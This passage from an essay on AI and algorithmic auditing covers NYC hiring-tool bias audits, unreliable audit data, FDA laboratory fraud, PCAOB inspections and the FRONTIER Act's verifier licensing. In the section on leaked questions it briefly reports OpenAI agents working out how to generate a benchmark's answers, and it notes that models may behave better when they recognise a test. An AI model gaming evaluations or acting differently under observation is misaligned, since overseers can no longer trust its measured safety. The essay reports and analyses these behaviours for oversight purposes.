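Officials who receive the full text can leak it, and some companies will reasonably worry about a government that also buys their products or dislikes their politics. Confidentiality rules and penalties for leaks reduce this risk. They seem a reasonable condition for access to the full text when the government is relying on the report to approve or tolerate a system, because otherwise the company decides how much its regulator may know.

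Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach of Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August for further details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Kahn argues for a regulator that can investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

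A legal duty would also ease the pressure that the investigators described, since a company couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing to admit anyone next time. But staff may be less open with an investigator who can punish their employer. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the outside team at some length, and they might have said less with a lawyer beside them. Aviation addresses this by separating the people who investigate an accident from those who assign blame. Lawmakers could do the same for AI. A company would have to admit independent investigators after a serious incident, including one during internal testing, and the investigators would choose their own questions and send the regulator their full report.

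## Unreliable data

An auditor can calculate correctly, report everything and still be wrong if the data are bad. Data are *reliable* for an audit if their faults are too small to change its conclusion. Five properties matter:

| Property | What it requires | How to check it for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The data come from the source the report names | Copy the records from the tool's own database instead of accepting a spreadsheet |
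| Accuracy | Each record is true | Trace a random sample of rows back to the original applications |
| Completeness | No relevant record is missing | Trace a random sample of original applications forward to the spreadsheet |
| Fit | The people in the data resemble those the tool will judge | Compare the jobs, dates and applicants with current ones |
| Protection | Nobody could change the records unnoticed | Compare the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, with one recorded earlier |

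An auditor checks accuracy by tracing the records provided back to their source, and completeness by tracing records from the source to the data provided. An auditor can easily do only the first. In the earlier example, the employer handed over 400 applications and left out 150. The auditor could trace all 400 back to real applicants without finding anything wrong. But if the auditor picked ten applications at random from the job board's list of everyone who applied, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one was missing from the spreadsheet.

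This works only if the list comes from the job board. If the employer supplies both the list and the spreadsheet, the auditor learns only that two of the employer's files match.

Auditees supply most audit data because usually nobody else has it. An auditor who can't check the data independently should make the conclusion conditional ("if these records are complete, the ratio is 0.89") and list which figures they confirmed and which they took on trust. Asking for more of the same data may not help. In the experiments on manipulated evidence, an auditor who saw only a model's predictions could only guess whether the developer had swapped them.

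### What New York City lets auditors use

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the most evidence on data in AI audits. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so this audit would have revealed the low selection rate for Black women in the first example.

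Unlike the imaginary city rule in that example, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from federal guidelines. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones.

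The city's rules specify what kind of data an auditor may use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they largely leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### Pooled data

*§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, in the Rules of the City of New York, normally requires an audit to use *historical data*, which employers collected while using the tool. Employers can pool their data. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

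The rule doesn't say how much of the pool must come from the employer that relies on it. A bad result at one employer can therefore disappear:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All the others | 1,960 of 4,900 | 1,764 of 4,900 | 0.90 |
| The pool | 2,000 of 5,000 | 1,784 of 5,000 | 0.89 |

The employer in the first row can publish the 0.89 as the result of its audit.

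Pooling can also make fair employers look bad. Suppose one employer gets 900 men and 100 women and selects half of each group, while another gets 100 men and 900 women and selects a tenth of each. Neither favours men, but the pooled selection rates are 46% for men and 14% for women, a ratio of 0.30. This could easily happen because employers in a pool need not be hiring for the same type of position, as *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) confirms. Publishing each employer's own ratio next to the pooled one would fix both problems, at least for employers with enough applicants.

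Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, all in audits by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers might explain these duplicates, but the reports didn't include an explanation.

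#### Test data

An auditor may use *test data*, meaning any data other than historical data, if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The department has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data. The summary only has to explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and where the test data came from.

About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and in another 9% they couldn't identify the type of data. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

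The department's guidance may also reward employers for not collecting demographic information, because it lets them use test data instead. An employer that never asks applicants about race can therefore get a reassuring audit based on invented applicants, while a competitor that does ask has to publish results for its real applicants.

#### Choosing the period and the cutoff

The law doesn't say which months the historical data must cover, though the department says an audit should explain any limit. Employers can therefore choose a period with favorable results. For example, a tool might select 40% of men and 30% of women, a true ratio of 0.75, from 200 applicants of each sex per quarter. In any one quarter, the measured ratio has about a one in three chance of reaching 0.8. An employer that calculates the ratio for four quarters and submits the best one has a nearly 80% chance of reporting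 at least 0.8. Researchers cited by Gerchick and colleagues call such practices "discrimination-hacking".

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities at every possible cutoff, which would also help when several employers use the same tool with different cutoffs.

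### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Local Law 144 excludes them from the ratios. The summary has to state how many there are, but it doesn't have to state how many of them the tool selected. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

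Take a tool that assessed 1,000 applicants. It selected 100 of the 400 in group A, 80 of the 400 in group B, and 20 of the 200 whose group is unknown. The true impact ratio depends on who those 200 people are:

| The 200 unknown applicants | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 100 of 400 (25%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.80 |
| All in B | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 0.67 |
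| All in A | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 |
| The 20 selected in A, the 180 rejected in B | 120 of 420 (28.6%) | 80 of 580 (13.8%) | 0.48 |
| The 20 selected in B, the 180 rejected in A | 100 of 580 (17.2%) | 100 of 420 (23.8%) | 0.72, with A worse off |

The published 0.80 is therefore compatible with severe bias against B, no bias, and moderate bias against A.

The extreme rows are unlikely, but a much less extreme split could also change the result. If the tool selected 10% of the unknown applicants from each group, an even split would give a ratio of 0.82. The ratio falls below 0.8 once more than about 112 of the 200 unknown applicants (56%) are in B. An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by asking a random sample of them which group they belong to, though some would probably decline again.

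Gerchick and colleagues calculated a similar range for the published audits. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, and that the tool might have selected none or all of them. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and there are *x* unknown applicants, its selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

For group B in the example, this gives 80/600 to 280/600, or 13% to 47%. Dividing by A's 25% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.87. If the audit also disclosed that 20 unknown applicants were selected, the same assumption would give a single ratio of 0.67. Publishing the number of unknown applicants selected takes almost no effort, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

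Depending on the groups to which the unknown applicants belonged, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the assumption that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. These percentages measure how often a published pass depends on the auditor's assumptions about applicants whose group is unknown, not how many tools are biased.

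The department doesn't allow auditors to fill the gaps by guessing an applicant's group, for instance from a name. This caution is statistically justified because wrong guesses usually make groups look more alike. Suppose the true selection rates are 25% for A and 19% for B, a ratio of 0.76. If the groups are the same size and software misclassifies 10% of each, the measured rates become 24.4% and 19.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.80. An auditor who knew the software's error rate could correct for this, so a future rule could permit guesses as a supplement, reported separately from the main result.

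### Groups too small to measure

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to CIO Dive, the summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

Small groups produce erratic ratios, so a fair tool can fail by chance, as in the earlier example with 40 men and 40 women. A biased tool can also pass by chance. If it gives each member of a group of 15 a 12.5% chance and everyone else a 25% chance, it will still pass about 29% of the time. A ratio for 15 people is therefore weak evidence of either bias or fairness.

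But the 2% limit is based on a group's share of the applicants, while precision depends on the number of people in the group. A large employer with 100,000 applicants can leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough to measure the selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. A small employer with 100 applicants has to report a ratio for a group of two. A minimum number of people would make more sense, perhaps with several years of data combined.

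The exclusions mostly affect Indigenous applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that the categories for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives often had few or no applicants. With so few applicants, even a little missing data means the true ratio could be almost anything. An official checking whether a tool is fair to these groups would need test data designed for the purpose, or data from many employers.

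### Why published audits are a self-selected sample

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers to find out how many had posted audits. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

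| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice that they use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies to its own hiring, and of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The students may also have missed reports that were hard to find, or notices that employers send only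 to applicants.

An employer therefore appears in the sample only if it decides that the law applies, pays for an audit and posts it. Withholding a bad result may be rational. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low one carries no penalty under the law, but an applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but nobody outside the company knows why.

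The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet audit workers in the companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short. These findings could both be true if employers mostly publish good results. For example, if half of 100 tools fail, and employers post 90% of the good results but only 10% of the bad ones, readers see 45 passes and five failures.

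In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, however, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a report can contain dozens of ratios (the 386 came from only 13 different reports) and small groups often produce a low ratio by chance. Still, many employers do seem to post some unfavourable numbers. The safest conclusion is that neither study can show what share of hiring tools in New York are biased, or whether the law has reduced that share.

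Changes over time are also hard to follow. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old report. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. They recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive. This would preserve old results, but it would still omit employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them.

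### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors interviewed officials, read the department's policies, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and rechecked the department's reviews of published bias audits.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Although the potential violations are unproven, the difference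 is too large to explain by a few doubtful cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether violations had occurred.

Some faults need no technical expertise to spot. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the stated selection rate for a group didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, though all three figures were in the same table. Rounding might explain some of these cases but not all. Department staff could have checked the division and asked the auditor to explain the discrepancy.

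The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because the department relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and 75% of the state's test calls about hiring tools never reached it. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The 32 companies are also a biased sample, because they came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published an audit. The review therefore provides no evidence about employers that should have published one and didn't.

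The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the city to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, whereas Wright and colleagues write that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the duplicates, so they have a commercial interest in how strictly the city checks this work. The city should settle whether it can investigate without a complaint, since complaints can't expose many violations when applicants don't know that a tool has assessed them.

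### Leaked questions and faulty graders

One problem with testing language models is that published test questions can end up in their training data. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more capable than it is, so an official may be stricter than necessary. But if the model has learned the expected responses to a test of safe behaviour, it looks safer than it is, and the official may approve a model that should have failed.

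An auditor can check for leaks by writing new questions. Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 published dangerous requests (98%) but only 440 of 500 new ones (88%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points, and this gap is 10. The new requests might just be harder to recognise as dangerous, so the auditor should also try both sets on an older model, trained before the published set came out. If the older model refuses both sets equally often, a leak is the most likely explanation, and the auditor should rely on the 88% figure and keep the new requests secret.

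Answers can also leak during the test, as they did when OpenAI's agents worked out how to generate the answers to ExploitGym. A high score would then have measured their skill at cheating, which is useful to know but not what the test was meant to measure.

Automated graders are another source of error. A test may produce far more answers than people can read, so auditors often have an AI model mark each answer as harmful or harmless. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 288 answers, of which 90 are harmful and 198 are harmless. The auditor would report a failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

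If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. But when harm is rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. An auditor who thinks the false alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 2% would estimate a harm rate of only 0.4%. To measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 75,000 harmless answers by hand, which is the kind of work an automated grader is meant to avoid.

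Having people read all 288 flagged answers is more practical. They would find 90 harmful ones and remove the false alarms. The ten the grader missed are harder to find because they are among 9,712 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. The auditor could estimate how many harmful answers the grader misses by planting known harmful answers among the real ones, provided the planted answers are as subtle as the real harmful ones.

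Such errors occur in serious work too. The model that read transcripts for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach made mistakes, but the investigators disclosed them. If an audit report gives only the grader's final count, readers cannot correct for the grader's errors.

### Falsified data from outside laboratories

Getting the data from someone other than the auditee isn't enough to solve these problems, as medical device testing shows. Device makers often hire outside laboratories to test, for example, whether a material harms living tissue, and submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

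In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), the FDA warned that a growing number of these laboratories were producing data that were invented, copied from other submissions or otherwise unreliable. In September 2024, it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, about poor oversight and animal care. It stopped accepting their data in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025). According to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, each laboratory had several times reused another study's results or produced data that were otherwise false or invalid. The agency will reject every study from both laboratories until they have dealt with the problems.

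The laboratories didn't make or sell the devices, so they were outsiders in the same sense as an AI auditor. The FDA didn't explain in its notices why the laboratories copied old results, but copying saves the cost of a new study, and the device maker paying for the study is unlikely to complain about a good result. The auditors in Gujarat who reported pollution readings just under the limit had similar incentives.

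Accreditation doesn't solve the problem either. The FDA encourages device makers to use laboratories accredited under its own scheme, but says this doesn't replace an independent assessment of the data. It expects makers to notice results that are clearly improbable or impossible, or that don't fit what the makers know about the device. An auditor of hiring tools could apply the same test to an audit in which every group has exactly the same selection rate.

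Makers can't detect every kind of fraud, however. The FDA acknowledges that a company may struggle to tell whether a laboratory copied data from an unrelated submission. The agency can detect such copying more easily because it receives many companies' submissions and can compare them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed the identical results in New York only after combining the reports into a single dataset. A regulator that requires audit data in a standard format could run this comparison automatically on every new report.

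Rejecting all of a laboratory's work is a harsh penalty, because some makers lose valid studies and patients may wait longer for good devices, but it gives makers a strong reason to check a laboratory before hiring it. But in June 2026, more than a year after the FDA stopped accepting data from the two laboratories, an agency notice still described an increase in unreliable data from outside testers (quoted in Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions*, 2026).

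## Supervising the auditors

A licence shows that an auditor seemed fit to practise on the day the regulator granted it. The auditor's later reports deserve trust only if a bad report is likely to be discovered and the auditor would then lose more than it had gained from the report. A supervisor can find bad audits by inspecting audit files or repeating audits. It can penalise the auditors responsible by withdrawing their accreditation, and the law can penalise them through lawsuits and the publication of each auditor's record.

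### Finding bad audits

An inspector of *audit files* reads the notes, samples and calculations behind a report and judges whether they support its conclusion. This takes little work because the inspector doesn't repeat the audit. But a tidy file can still be wrong. If the employer in the hiring example hides 150 applications and the auditor doesn't notice, the inspector probably won't either.

Inspection also depends on someone keeping the audit file. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an IVO to keep the materials behind each assessment for at least five years and show them to the government on request. For the ordinary compliance audit, it would require only that the developer keep the report, so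 an inspector might have no audit file to review.

In a *repeat audit*, a second body redoes some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This can catch a fault that doesn't show in the first auditor's file. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order extra assessments, which might serve this purpose. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry them out, and an IVO repeating its own work has an obvious reason to get the same answer.

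### Making bad audits expensive

*Withdrawal of accreditation* ends an auditor's business in that field. The threat is credible only if other auditors can take over the work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction connected with its audits of Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the collapse had reduced the number of dominant accounting firms from five to four, and a regulator would now hesitate to destroy another. Fines or a temporary ban on new clients are easier to use.

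*Liability* lets people harmed by a false assurance sue the auditor, even if the regulator noticed nothing. But lawsuits are slow, and an auditor can't pay out more than its assets and insurance.

*Publication* of an auditor's faults works through reputation. A bad record should drive away clients who want a credible audit, though it might attract those who want a lenient one. The main example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of US-listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but it publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. In March 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released a withheld part of an earlier report because the firm had not fixed the problems in time.

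### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since the late 1990s. Its job was to assess that system and the design documents and visit the company periodically. According to the EU Court of Justice, it visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the industrial gel in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

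One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for damages to national law. Schmitt lost, but in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaches its duties. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did what the law required and that PIP deceived it too.

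The 2017 rule is weak because the stricter duty begins with suspicion, and an auditor who examines little will have few reasons for suspicion. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU has since changed the rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

An AI auditor has one advantage over TÜV Rheinland, because it can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, while industrial silicone has the same composition whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Surgeons could also remove the implants, but nobody can recall a model's weights after people have copied them.

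### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets approved Boeing employees check parts of a design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, they checked much of the safety analysis for MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

The analysis missed several dangers, some of which Boeing staff knew about. MCAS acted on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could activate it. After flight tests, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. A House committee's 2020 report found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had not passed on what they knew.

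Congress responded in 2020 with a law that makes the FAA approve the individuals who do this work, forbids manufacturers to interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's employees, who resemble the makers that assess their own systems under the EU AI Act. In other ways, AI is harder to oversee. The FAA had its own engineers and decades of accident data, and regulators could ground every MAX within days of the second crash. The oversight failure involving the stabiliser could easily recur with AI, since a developer can strengthen a model after an assessor has examined it. The FRONTIER Act requires a supplementary report when this happens, but that helps only if the IVO learns of the change.

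### Company accounts

The PCAOB's inspectors have found serious faults in a large share of the audits they examine. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest rates for the six largest US firms, which the PCAOB published in August:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
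| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

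#### What a deficiency means

The table shows the share of audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures. In one of the three deficient Deloitte audits, the firm had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. None of the three led to a corrected opinion.

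The inspected audits aren't a representative sample either. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, the PCAOB chose 48 mainly for their risk, 12 at random and four for a special topic. All three deficient audits were among the 48. That is encouraging for Deloitte, but with no deficiencies in only 12 random audits, the 95% upper bound on its deficiency rate is still about 22%. Inspectors also read only part of each audit.

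#### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors relax?

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that the four largest firms improved this much. It puts the probability that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to 14% or 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can contest draft findings in private, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms did so successfully, though the post says this is speculation.

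EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the PCAOB saw improvement across a broad range of firms. The 8% rate is also less surprising given earlier rates. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the four firms' rate as 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022. Such large swings could come from changes in the audits, the inspectors or which audits were inspected, and the published rates can't show which.

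A supervisor of AI auditors could check whether its inspectors' standards have changed by having them reassess a few old audit files every year without knowing the earlier result. If a file that failed in 2028 passes in 2030, the inspectors have become more lenient.

Even a good PCAOB for AI would have much less to judge auditors by. Accounting standards are detailed, and false accounts often come to light when a company runs out of money. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, only "roughly five" companies would need an IVO, so a supervisor could never calculate rates from 64 audits per firm.

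### When an IVO would lose its licence

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of these:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified lack acceptable safeguards.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
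- It has broken its other duties under the bill's section on verification.

The ground about failed models matters most because it concerns results. An IVO that reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy can avoid this ground only by showing that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out the remedy.

Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. An outcome rule is hard to satisfy with paperwork, and it doesn't require the government to specify the right tests in advance. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, King likewise prefers licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law.

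#### Vigilance or over-reporting

The more it costs an IVO to report a doubt, the less the rule rewards vigilance. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million, and if an IVO passes a faulty safeguard, there is a 50% chance that someone will later establish the fault. Staying silent about a doubt that has probability *q* of being a real fault then costs the IVO *q* × $5 million on average. The IVO is better off reporting every doubt above 2% if reporting costs $100,000 in extra work and irritation, but only doubts above 20% if reporting is likely to lose the client and costs $1 million.

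An IVO with 50 doubts, each with a 3% chance of being real, would report all 50 in the first case and none in the second. The long list would contain one or two real faults on average, and the developer might overlook them among the rest. The bill does not penalise honest false alarms, so the developer's annoyance is the main limit on defensive reporting. This limit works badly because a developer will most resent an accurate report of a serious fault.

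The condition about remedies also gives an IVO worried about its licence a reason to recommend drastic remedies that the developer is likely to ignore. Suppose an IVO recommends a new filter, the developer installs it, and the model still proves unsafe. The IVO loses its licence because the developer followed its advice. If it had recommended cancelling the release and the developer had refused, it would have kept its licence.

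The rule also makes no allowance for faults that no competent assessor could have found. If even an excellent IVO has a 2% chance per client per year of missing one that later emerges, then over ten years an IVO with one client has an 18% chance of losing its licence, and an IVO with five clients has a 64% chance. The busiest and most experienced firm would be the most likely to lose its licence. An Under Secretary with only two or three licensed IVOs might avoid making the finding.

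A better rule would make revocation mandatory for dishonesty and for missing faults that a competent assessor would have found, and allow lesser penalties otherwise. To discourage IVOs from padding reports with unlikely faults, each IVO could state how likely it thinks each reported fault is to be real. The Under Secretary could then investigate a sample and score the estimates by their average squared error. If only 3% of the reported faults were real, an IVO that estimated 50% for each would have an error of 0.25, while one that estimated 3% would have an error of about 0.03.

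#### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill relies heavily on revocation because it nearly abolishes liability. Even the one exception to an IVO's immunity, for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, is hard to use. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to get the case dismissed. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack covered by the bill could not sue at all, even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but sets no fine for doing so. The penalty under the bill is loss of the licence, although other laws on false statements might apply.

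There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection from liability. Unlimited liability adds little deterrence, since a firm can't lose more than it has, and it could leave nobody willing to do the work. The PIP cases also show how long victims may wait. But a cap would meet the objection to unlimited liability better than immunity would. If an IVO earning $5 million a year were liable for negligence up to ten times that amount, it could probably buy insurance, and the insurer would have a reason to check its work. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, as long as it doesn't leave a liability gap.

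### An audit regulator or government testing

No organization oversees auditors of frontier AI developers the way the PCAOB oversees auditors of public companies. Desai wants auditors under the White House Accord to face independent quality review, but the Accord doesn't provide for it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The alternative is for government scientists to test the models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute already does with some models.

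Brundage and colleagues favour private auditing partly because it doesn't rely entirely on governments for expertise. Private firms can usually pay more, and a regulator that checks audits needs fewer specialists than one that conducts them. But government testers have an advantage on weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Governments can also recruit people able to test frontier models, as the British institute has done.

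A non-profit can revise its methods faster than a government agency because it doesn't have to follow the usual government procedures, though the need for official approval would take away some of this advantage. The PCAOB itself is too slow to be a good example. Its August 2026 reports mostly concern accounts for years ending in 2024, and a frontier developer can replace its models several times in 20 months. Government testers could examine a model before its release, but a queue could delay useful products, and the law would have to specify what happens if the testers don't finish in time.

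The *cost* of government testing would be small compared with what large developers spend on AI. A team of 100 government testers at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year. Five companies that met the bill's spending threshold would together spend at least $16.7 billion a year on AI, so a levy of about 0.24% of that spending would pay for the team. An audit regulator would be cheaper, but developers would also have to pay the private auditors.

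The *risk of capture*, meaning that a supervisor comes to serve the firms it supervises, is serious for both. *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors. These changes show that a body outside the government can still change direction when the government does, though they don't prove capture. Government testers are even more exposed to an administration that wants a model for its own purposes or dislikes the company that built it.

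Private audits and government testing work better together. Private auditors are better placed to examine a whole company over many months, while government testers could concentrate on biological and cyber weapons. The government's results would also show the supervisor which auditors had missed something, so it would not have to judge them by their files alone.

### A regulator without technical staff

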